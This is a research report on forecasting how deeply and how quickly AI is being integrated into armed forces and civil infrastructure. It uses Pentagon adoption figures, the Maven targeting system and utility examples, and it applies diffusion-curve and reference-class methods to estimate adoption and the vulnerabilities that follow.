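# Forecasting how fast AI will be built into military and civil infrastructure, and what vulnerabilities follow

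## What does forecasting the integration of AI involve?

Armed forces and the operators of power grids, waterworks, railways and telephone networks are putting artificial intelligence into their daily work. Much of that AI sorts information or makes predictions, and some adjusts equipment. Forecasting the integration of AI means estimating how far this will have gone by a given date, usually one to five years ahead, and which weaknesses will have come with it. Forecasters draw on older research into how technologies spread, and on nearly fifty years of research into how people share tasks with automatic machines.

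In this report, an organisation has integrated an AI system once the system does part of the organisation's regular work. Trials and rarely used licences do not count. The stakes are highest in the armed forces and in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, transport, communications and finance whose loss would seriously harm a society.

### Capability, use and dependence

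People who disagree about the pace of AI are often talking about different quantities. Capability is what a system can do, usually as measured in a test. Use is how many people or organisations work with the system and how much they let it do. Dependence means an organisation can no longer do a task acceptably without the AI.

What an AI model can do is a poor guide to how much people will use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will take decades to transform economies, gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers. The exam rewards memorisation, which language models are good at, and leaves out most of a lawyer's daily work. User counts can also mislead. According to a survey the essay cites, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely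 that it touched only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are dated, though any survey that counts only users can still overstate how much AI is used.

The amount of control that people give an AI also does not follow from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-bounded task. A large gain in capability may therefore change nothing in a control room whose managers insist on approving each step, and an impatient manager can give real control to software that is not good enough to have it.

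Dependence is the hardest to observe, because it may not show until the system fails. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries describe how it builds up in their joint guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage, and may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. On September 24, 2026, Utility Dive reported that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency".

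An organisation can come to depend on an AI that only gives people information. Utilities, for example, already use deep learning to forecast electricity demand. If the analysts who could produce a forecast by other means have left, the utility depends on the model.

### Four depths of integration

Depth of integration is how much an organisation allows the AI to do. Four levels are enough for most purposes.

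| Depth | Military example | Civil example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI informs a person | Software summarises a night's sensor reports for a staff officer | A model forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand |
| The AI recommends an action | Software proposes a list of targets, and a commander chooses among them | Software suggests a new pump setting, and an operator decides whether to enter it |
| The AI acts after approval | A computer finds and identifies a target, and the pilot authorises the weapon's release | Software prepares the new pump setting and applies it once an operator confirms |
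| The AI acts alone | A computer finds the target, identifies it and releases the weapon | Software changes the pump setting with nobody's confirmation |

Systems at the two shallower levels are often called decision-support systems. This software sorts information or proposes actions, and a person decides. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas power grid, covers both levels, describing machine learning that improves forecasts or gives operators recommendations in real time.

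A person has the last word both when an AI system recommends an action and when it acts after approval, but the second arrangement leaves that person less to do. An operator who must enter a pump setting by hand has to at least read the number. An operator who is asked to confirm a prepared change can click once without checking it, and probably will after a few hundred changes have been correct.

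The weapon examples in the table come from a laboratory experiment reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014). Pilots had tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks, and only targeting was automated. They responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer found the target but left weapon release to them than when it did all the targeting. Taking away the weapon release decision seems to have slowed their monitoring, even though that task was never automated. One experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that changing how deeply one task is automated can affect performance on others.

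Some scales have more than four levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their history from the ten levels that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use today. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The system contacts an "approver" only when it reaches a step that someone has marked as risky. On the four-level scale, such a system counts as acting alone for most steps and acting after approval for a few. Depth therefore describes a task rather than a whole product, and a single product can have several depths at once.

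The depth of integration matters most where software monitors or controls physical equipment such as valves, breakers and signals. The computers that do this are called operational technology. Engineers commonly describe them using the Purdue model, which has sensors and actuators at the bottom, then local controllers that each regulate a single process, then supervisory systems for a production line or site, and the ordinary business network at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive machine learning mostly in the lower layers and large language models mostly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the layers below. Some modern local controllers already run small pre-trained models that help to balance loads or hold a process in a safe state. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology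 environments.

Agents could shorten that distance. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It might search a database, run a simulation, write up the result and file it. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents for interconnection studies, which determine how a new power plant or a large customer can join the grid. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, the agents prepare data and run the analyses, and engineers make every final decision. Amazon Web Services, which sells the product, says it cuts data preparation from about two weeks of manual work to hours.

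The word "agent" on a product is weak evidence of deep integration. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes in its survey of definitions that most agents are not fully autonomous. A better test is whether the system can write data or only read it, a distinction made in Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten* ("From assistant to autonomous agent"), an article on German grid operators. The article compares a research institute's agent for the grid control room, which can only read data in its pilots, with a pilot in a distribution company's planning office, which copies details from scanned documents into the planning data. On this evidence, the planning office has the deeper integration, though most people would guess the control room.

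### Why the number of users misleads

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker, an accident or the AI's own behaviour can turn into harm. The number of users, which is the figure surveys report, is a poor measure of vulnerability because it leaves out what the AI controls and whether anyone checks its output. Suppose a water company uses AI that errs once in every 1,000 outputs. Its 400 office workers each ask for one summary a day, which gives 0.4 wrong summaries a day. If readers catch nine errors in ten, one gets through every 25 days. The company also has a single AI pump controller that makes 40 changes a day on its own. Nobody is placed to catch its errors, so a wrong change also gets through every 25 days. A survey would record 400 users in the office and perhaps none at the pump, even though the pump's errors affect the flow of water and the office's only muddle an email.

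How long the problem lasts then depends on how much the company relies on the controller. The company can fix the problem by switching the controller off, with some loss of efficiency, but only if its operators still know how to set the pumps by hand. This is presumably why CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control for every process that uses AI.

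The number of machines that run an AI system can be a poor guide to how much damage its failure would cause, as an outage that did not involve AI has shown. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines, and said the damage was broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

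A more contested, psychological claim is that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, bases the claim on 18 earlier studies that members of the team had pooled. Higher automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer performance after a failure and a poorer understanding of what the system was doing.

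Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex workplaces, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. They tested trained crews on a nuclear power plant simulation and found no such penalty. Wickens and colleagues reply that the computer aid in that study never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with that. They are defending their own finding, but the objection looks sound. They also concede that their pooled studies included few real operators in realistic settings, and that whether the penalty occurs there remains an open question.

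A forecaster can therefore treat the lumberjack effect as likely but unproven. The argument from depth does not depend on it, because when an AI acts alone, no person can stop its mistake before it reaches the equipment. The number of users does matter in one situation, when many organisations rely on the same supplier and all fail together.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Nobody can show the forecast "AI will soon run the grid" to be wrong, because "soon" has no date, "run" could mean any of the four depths, and "the grid" could be any of many grids. The forecast does have some basis. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

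A checkable forecast names an organisation, a measurable event, a date, a probability and the source that will be used to judge whether the event happened. People most often forget the source. Without one, two honest forecasters can watch the same events and both claim to have been right.

The slogan yields at least two questions of this kind, one of which concerns planning. According to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*, Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading a three-year, $14.2 million project to build GridFM, an AI model of the US electric grid, and the New York Independent System Operator, which runs that state's transmission grid, is a partner. The question is whether, by December 31, 2029, the New York operator will state in a published planning document that it uses GridFM, or a model built on it, in its regular studies. Partnership in the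 project would not be enough for a yes, since the operator could help develop GridFM without integrating it into its own work.

The other question concerns control. By December 31, 2029, will ERCOT state in its published operating procedures that a machine-learning system chooses the instructions that go to power plants, with no operator approving each one? The question has to specify machine learning because conventional programs have automated parts of critical infrastructure for many years, so a question about "automation" might resolve yes on the day someone asked it. The word "chooses" excludes the case where a conventional program works out the instructions from a machine-learning model's demand forecast.

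For illustration, a forecaster might give 35% to the planning question and 2% to the control question. The gap matters because the original slogan covers both events. Probabilities also let others check a forecaster's accuracy, though only over many forecasts, since about 35 in 100 of the events to which she gives 35% should happen. If the source has reported nothing by the deadline, the answer is no, so such questions measure what organisations disclose. This is a serious limit for forecasts about armed forces, which keep much of their practice secret, and forecasters may have to settle for questions about budgets and contracts.

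A forecasting question can be precise and still fail to measure integration. For example, GridFM's builders aim for a billion simulations a day. Asking whether they will reach that target would test what the model can do, but not whether anyone relies on it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same criticism of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%, but the essay argues that the definition is too thin for this figure to reveal more than almost nothing about the effects of AI.

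### From forecasts to tests

Published documents don't capture everything that follows from integration, especially how people will behave when a system they rely on goes wrong. One way to find out is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which participants play roles and respond to an unfolding scenario. For example, the managers of a waterworks might be told that their pump software has been giving odd settings since the morning. They would have to work out who may switch it off and whether anyone on the night shift knows the manual settings. The facilitator might then add that, an hour later, the supplier is not answering the phone. The exercise exposes gaps in the plan without putting the real waterworks at risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to include AI failures and attacks on AI systems in their incident response plans, and an exercise is an inexpensive way to test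 such a plan before anyone needs it.

A forecaster first has to establish how many organisations use AI now and how deeply they have integrated it. The next step is to estimate which organisations will let AI do what, and by when. Those estimates, together with a judgement of the organisations' dependence on AI, indicate where the weaknesses will lie. Exercises and other tests can then probe those weaknesses, and may expose unnoticed assumptions in the forecast. An error at the start affects every later step, so the forecast depends heavily on how well anyone can measure what armed forces and utilities are doing with AI now.

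## How much AI is already in use in armed forces and civil infrastructure?

By late 2026, roughly half of the people who work for the US Department of Defense had used its chatbot service at least once, and about one in six used it almost every day. Few utilities or other armed forces publish such counts. The public evidence is patchy, but it suggests that most AI in these organisations informs people or recommends actions. When AI acts alone, it usually does one narrow task, such as blocking a suspicious card payment.

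That narrow work mostly uses older machine learning, in which a model is trained for a single purpose, such as recognising vehicles in drone video or predicting tomorrow's electricity demand. Large language models, which write text and can attempt many kinds of task, have spread through offices since 2023 but are only beginning to be used in operations. Surveys of "AI" use often count both together, so a jump in chatbot accounts can be mistaken for a change in how a brigade or a power grid runs.

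### Chatbots in the Pentagon's offices

GenAI.mil is a portal that gives US service members, defence civilians and contractors access to commercial language models. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. A senior official told Harper (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*) that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the launch.

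GenAI.mil gained users quickly at first. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, a War Department press release from February 2026, reported more than one million unique users after two months. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* shows posters in the Pentagon urging employees to try the service, so some of these users may have tried it only once. The total was 1.3 million after five months (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*) and almost 1.7 million by July 2 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Officials were still reporting 1.7 million on September 22. Perhaps most of the people who wanted to try the service had done so by July, or perhaps the officials were repeating an old number.

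The next day, September 23, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure. Both conflict with the earlier total, because the number of people using the service in a week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined the portal on August 31 and may have brought in users that the older total missed, or one of the officials may have been counting visits.

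Claims about daily use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, differ by a factor of three. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September another official, James Mazol, told DefenseScoop that about half a million used it "pretty much every day". Mazol's figure is more believable, because the Department of War reports on its website that 1.6 million people "have used" the platform in its first six months. Michael seems to have counted everyone who had ever logged in as a daily user.

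The number of prompts also suggests that average use is light. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by May, which is about 44 each in five months, or two a week.

Most of this work is at the shallowest depth, where a person reads the AI's draft and decides what to do with it. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress, which he said took five hours of staff time instead of 200. The ChatGPT version handles unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

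Agents may be more deeply embedded in the work, though it is hard to tell how deeply. Harper reports that the workforce had created 100,000 of them by April, while Edwards gives "hundreds of thousands" for about the same time. Neither number shows how many agents people still use, or whether the agents can change records or only produce text. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that in November an Army captain described an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another that cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team built both agents, so the time savings are the developer's own figures.

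### Agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, SpaceX, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection and Microsoft to bring AI to its classified networks. Edwards says it is intended for understanding situations, combining data and supporting decisions. This would bring language models much closer to military operations than GenAI.mil has so far.

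The agreements do not show that anyone is using the models there. Almost five months later, Mazol said the department was "going to proliferate" frontier models to its secret and top secret networks, so the general rollout had not yet happened. Some classified offices may already have had such models under other arrangements.

ChatGPT's arrival on the unclassified portal gives a rough idea of the delay to expect. The department announced it in early February and opened it to users on August 31, more than six months later. The same delay from May 1 would end in mid-November, though classified networks have stricter requirements. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but a contract dispute kept it off the portal.

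### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is much closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and the software company Palantir builds it. Maven shows drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data in one display, and uses computer vision to pick out objects in the images (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The computer vision is older machine learning. By March 2026, every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

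About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Mazol said at an event covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began between those dates. Stanley said at the same event that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials also say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the campaign.

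Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. Many officers work in parallel, so the rate does not prove that anyone rushed, but it raises the question of how well people checked the targets. The officials' figures include neither the quality of those checks nor the number of targets that Maven found first.

Officials publicly disagree about how deeply AI is integrated. Michael said in June that a specialised group still draws up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps to choose when to strike, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. This seems to conflict with officials' statements that they used Maven to identify targets. Both could be true if people listed fixed sites in advance and Maven helped to find launchers and vehicles as they appeared, but this is a guess. In either case, Maven provides information and recommendations, and people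 decide whether to strike.

What Maven has replaced is better evidence of dependence than its number of users. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate computer systems, and Terrill writes that a Maven application has replaced the Marine Corps' manual process for filing situation reports. If Maven fails, staff may have no older system to go back to. The Pentagon also plans to keep Maven for a long time. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports that the deputy defence secretary ordered in a March 9 letter that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable funding, by the end of September.

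Even with Maven, access can far exceed use. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August summit, in a service with roughly 170,000 people on active duty. Since October 1, commands at every level have been able to give their people accounts, which only selected units had before. The number of Marines with access will therefore rise steeply, even if the number who use the program does not.

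### A battlefield trial with whiteboards

The Army is testing a platform called Next Generation Command and Control, which combines more than 40 applications in one display for soldiers and commanders. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes a mock battle at Fort Irwin, where the 4th Infantry Division used the platform for a week. Soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time.

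Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. The whiteboards show that these units could still work without the platform, though they may also be a sign of slow adoption. A division that learns on tablets from the start may not have that ability, and counting its tablets would not reveal the loss.

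How deeply the platform is integrated varies by application, and most of the uses Axios describes give people information. One monitoring tool quarantined an oddly behaving application by itself, but that tool may have been ordinary security software. The division's commander called the platform "ready but not done". The Army has requested $4 billion for it in fiscal 2027, which is evidence of the Army's plans rather than of current use.

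### Agents on military networks

The US military's deepest publicly described use of AI agents is in cyber operations. Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for jobs such as data engineering, and now uses them to run, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that all the work had "a human in the loop" and that the command would let agents do more on their own as they proved themselves.

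The phrase is imprecise. Eubank also said the agents check in with their human team every day. A daily check can catch a poor analysis before anyone relies on it, but it comes too late to stop a change an agent made that morning. On the four-level scale, some of these agents may act after approval, and others may act alone and be reviewed later.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that an October 5 memo ordered a small trial, within six months, of an AI-backed system for deciding how secret a piece of information is. Only designated officials may make that decision now. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for such decisions across the department. It adds nothing to a baseline of AI use in late 2026, because the trial had not started when the memo came out.

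### China, Ukraine and NATO

Other armed forces publish much less, and the kind of evidence varies by country. For NATO it consists largely of strategies and purchases. The alliance bought its own version of Maven for its operations command in 2025. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a foresight study for the Atlantic Council, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI is moving from experiments to the core of how the alliance will fight. The study draws on documents, interviews and an expert workshop, so it is a better guide to what NATO's planners expect than to what its units do. It recommends that NATO keep and rehearse backup systems for passing information, which suggests that Kunertova expects the alliance to depend on AI.

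Ukraine offers the clearest case of AI in weapons. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so some Ukrainian drones carry software that steers the last part of the flight after the pilot has chosen a target. Once the link is gone, the pilot can no longer intervene. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The share of Ukraine's drones that carry such software is less certain than this estimate.

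Outsiders rely heavily on contract notices to assess China's military use of AI. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Such notices show what the military wanted and who sold it, but not whether a unit uses the product, and the most sensitive purchases are presumably missing. A forecaster can be fairly confident that China is buying military AI widely, but should be much less confident about how extensively its forces use it.

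### Power, water and other civil sectors

The power sector uses older machine learning to make forecasts and advise operators, as at ERCOT. It uses language models and agents mostly in planning offices, as at Duke Energy.

AI acts on its own in some parts of the power system. Grid batteries earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, and programs such as Tesla's Autobidder place the bids automatically. Some local controllers also run small models that balance loads, according to joint guidance from CISA and its partners. These uses get less attention than chatbots, and a utility may not know that a supplier's device contains a model.

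Public evidence seems thinnest for water, where it consists largely of suppliers' case studies. Water companies use older machine learning to find leaks and predict demand, and a crew then decides where to dig. Data centre cooling plants also have pumps and valves, and Google's DeepMind reported in 2018 that software which had once recommended cooling settings to staff was now applying them directly, within safety limits, while operators could take back control at any time. Software has therefore been able to control this kind of equipment directly for at least eight years, so if few waterworks let it do so, a lack of technical knowledge is probably not the reason.

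Mobile phone networks have gone further. Equipment makers sell machine-learning software that switches off parts of a radio mast when traffic is low, without a person approving each change. A mistake may leave some customers with a poor signal until the software or an engineer corrects it, which helps explain why operators tolerate this.

Transport has the most visible AI that operates without a human driver, with Waymo's taxis carrying paying passengers in several US cities. It also has unusually good data on failures, because the US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Driverless metro trains have run on conventional software since the 1980s, so counting them as AI exaggerates how far integration has gone. Ordinary railways use machine learning mostly to predict which parts need maintenance.

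*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024) surveyed how deeply financial firms use AI as well as how many use it. It found that 75% of firms were using AI. Some 55% of the uses involved a degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Language models and similar general-purpose systems made up 17% of uses, a share that has probably grown since. The survey counts uses without weighting them, so a fraud model that screens every card payment at a large bank counts the same as a tool that summarises meetings for one team. The autonomous 2% could therefore easily account for a large share of all the decisions.

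The table gathers these findings. "ML" marks older machine learning and "LM" marks language models, including agents built on them.

| Sector | Informs | Recommends | Acts after approval | Acts alone | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US armed forces | GenAI.mil drafts (LM); Maven's display (ML) | Maven on targets; AI on the timing of strikes | Army cyber agents | Possibly some cyber agents, with daily review | Officials' statements |
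| Ukraine | Unclear | Unclear | Drones that steer the final approach (ML) | Unclear | Researchers' estimates |
| NATO | Its version of Maven (ML) | Its version of Maven | Unclear | Unclear | Purchases and strategies |
| China | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Contract notices |
| Power | Demand forecasts (ML) | Advice to grid operators (ML); connection studies (LM) | Little evidence | Battery bidding and some local controllers (ML) | Grid operators, trade press |
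| Water | Leak and demand prediction (ML) | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence | Suppliers' case studies |
| Transport | Maintenance prediction (ML) | Little evidence | Little evidence | Driverless taxis (ML) | Crash reports to regulators |
| Communications | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence | Radio power saving and data-centre cooling (ML) | Suppliers' and operators' reports |
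| Finance | Assistants for staff (LM) | Some automated decisions, with people involved | Some automated decisions, with people involved | Card fraud blocking (ML) | UK regulators' survey |

### What adoption figures leave out

The table has many gaps because the usual measures track access and use rather than how much work people delegate to AI. About 3 million people can use GenAI.mil, about 1.7 million have used it, and half a million use it nearly every day. The officials' statements don't include the number of people who let it finish a task without checking the result, though that number would matter most for a forecast of vulnerabilities.

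Spending is a poor substitute for data on how much AI is in use. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, but that is only the most it may spend. The Pentagon is also making AI a required part of training for its cybersecurity staff of about 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). This makes them more likely to use AI but doesn't show that any of them do.

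US federal agencies publish inventories that list particular uses of AI, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Most American utilities are companies or local bodies, so the inventories don't cover them either. The best public record of government AI therefore largely omits the organisations whose failures would do the most harm.

Secrecy could also make the trend in public figures misleading. If staff move their work from the unclassified version of GenAI.mil to a classified one, the published count may stay flat or fall while they use the AI for more serious tasks.

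Counting accounts overstates how much language models are used, while older machine learning inside controllers, masts and fraud filters is easy to miss. For a forecast about office work at the Pentagon, half a million near-daily users is a safer starting point than 1.7 million. No comparable figure exists for AI that controls equipment at power and water companies, so a forecaster has to start from a wide range and ask individual operators which processes they could still run by hand.

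## Which methods can forecast how fast integration will go?

Forecasters have six main methods for projecting an estimate of today's AI use a few years ahead: diffusion curves, reference classes, pipeline tracking, decomposition, expert judgement and scenarios. All six are older than modern AI, and each tends to produce a different kind of error.

Most published work on AI forecasting is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, rather than how fast AI will be integrated into infrastructure. AGI here means AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review that work for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They distinguish between a capability first existing, its deployment in ordinary work, and its measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually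 forecast the capability and economists the effects on society, so deployment, the stage closest to integration, gets the least attention. Language models drafted most of the review's text, though Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say they checked every reference.

### Diffusion curves

A diffusion curve shows how many potential users have adopted a technology over time. It is usually S-shaped, because adoption starts slowly, speeds up as users copy each other, and slows again as the supply of new users runs out. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

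N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t, and K is the ceiling, the number who will ever adopt. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, t0 is the date when half the ceiling has adopted, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Once a forecaster has chosen K, two dated counts give r and t0, because the formula rearranges to ln(N / (K − N)) = r(t − t0), which is a straight line in t.

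GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, provides such counts. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported 1.1 million unique users on February 2, 2026. By June 30 the total was 1.7 million, according to ExecutiveGov. The ceiling is harder to settle because figures for the department's workforce differ. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put it at 3.5 million in June, while Fortune (2026) put it at 3 million in September. The choice affects even estimates of current use. Fortune (2026) reported in June that less than half of the department's employees were using AI, but Michael's figure of 1.5 million users is 43% of 3.5 million people and exactly half of 3 million.

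With a ceiling of 3 million, ln(1.1/1.9) is −0.55 in February and ln(1.7/1.3) is 0.27 at the end of June. Dividing the difference, about 0.81, by the 4.9 months between them gives an r of 0.17 a month. The line through these two points crosses zero in mid-May, which is t0. The table repeats the calculation for ceilings of 3.5 million and 1.8 million, the latter a guess at how many staff have any reason to use a chatbot.

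| Ceiling K | Growth rate r, per month | Half of K reached | Forecast for September 22, 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 0.49 | Early January 2026 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| 3.0 million | 0.17 | Mid-May 2026 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| 3.5 million | 0.15 | Mid-July 2026 | 2.1 million | 3.3 million |

All three curves pass through the same two counts, yet by the end of 2027 the lowest and highest forecasts are about 1.5 million people apart. Two later counts, both from late September, conflict, since a total of 1.7 million users fits the low ceiling and up to 2 million a week fits the high ones. These counts can't be used to choose between the ceilings until the Pentagon explains what it counts. The low ceiling's fit is also weaker evidence, because its value of 1.8 million was guessed after the reported totals had flattened.

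The curves fit the months in between badly. On April 23 an official put the total at just over 1.2 million (DefenseScoop, 2026), but the curve with the 3 million ceiling gives 1.4 million for that date. The reported total rose by about 100,000 in the 80 days before April 23 and by about 500,000 in the 68 days after it, then stopped rising. Growth on a logistic curve speeds up once and slows down once, so the curve cannot fit a burst, a lull and a second burst. Part of the second burst may come from a change in what officials were counting. In the same week of May, CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million GenAI.mil users, and *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reported 1.5 million AI users across the department.

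The logistic curve also misses the launch. Traced back to December 9, 2025, the day the portal opened, the curve with the 3 million ceiling already has 900,000 users. Its growth depends on existing users, so it has no way to start from nothing. The marketing scholar Frank Bass dealt with this in 1969 by adding people who adopt without having seen anyone else do so:

dN/dt = (p + qN/K)(K − N)

The left side is the number of new users per unit of time, and K − N is the number of people who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising, and q measures imitation, whose effect grows with N/K, the share of people who have already adopted. At the Pentagon, outside influence included an email from the defence secretary inviting the whole workforce to try the service, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI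 System Options*.

When a product is too new to have its own data, forecasters often borrow p and q from earlier products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann pooled many such studies in 1990 and found averages of about 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 a year for q. With those values and a ceiling of 3 million, the model predicts that GenAI.mil would have about 14,000 users on February 2, when it actually had 1.1 million. Fitting the model to the early data instead overestimates later use. A Bass curve that starts from zero, reaches 1.1 million after 55 days and has a ceiling of 3 million must pass 2.4 million by June 30, even if q is zero. The likely reason for the overestimate is that leaders pushed adoption hardest in the first weeks, while the model keeps p constant.

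Neither formula measures depth. N rises by one whether a clerk asks for a poem or an officer lets an agent update supply records unchecked. The number of people who use the portal almost daily would be better to track, but officials have given that figure, half a million, only once, and one point is not enough to fit a curve. The number of custom agents is no better, since officials gave 100,000 in April and "more than 100,000" at the end of June. A diffusion curve could describe depth if someone counted, say, the waterworks where software changes pump settings on its own, but no public series of that kind seems to exist.

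### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. The forecaster chooses the cases before looking closely at the new technology, records when each began and when it reached routine use, and calculates the median and spread of the times between. She then adjusts the estimate for what is special about the new case.

| Technology | Beginning | Routine use | Years |
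|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon office chatbots | 2024: the Air Force opens its NIPRGPT chatbot | 2026: GenAI.mil passes a million users | 2 |
| Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships | 1973: prototype goes to sea | 1980: first ship fully fitted | 7 |
| Project Maven | 2017: project begins | 2026: every US combatant command uses its successor | 9 |
| Predator drone | 1994: first flight | 2005: Air Force declares it operational | 11 |
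| GPS | 1978: first satellite | 1995: full service | 17 |
| Phasor measurement units, which are fast sensors for power grids | 1988: prototype | About 2014: more than a thousand in North America | 26 |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance for F-16 fighters | Mid-1980s: development begins | 2014: in operational aircraft | Almost 30 |

The median is 11 years. Suppose a water company first tried an AI pump controller at the end of 2025, and a forecaster wants the probability that it will change settings on its own in regular service by the end of 2030. Only one of the seven technologies reached regular service within five years, which gives an estimate of 14%. With so few cases, statisticians often add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which raises the estimate to two in nine, or 22%.

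The dates depend heavily on how the forecaster defines routine use. The Predator first flew in 1994, was flying missions over Bosnia in 1995 and fired a missile in combat in 2001. Its time to routine use is therefore one, seven or 11 years, depending on the definition. A forecaster who chooses the definition after seeing the results can get almost any median.

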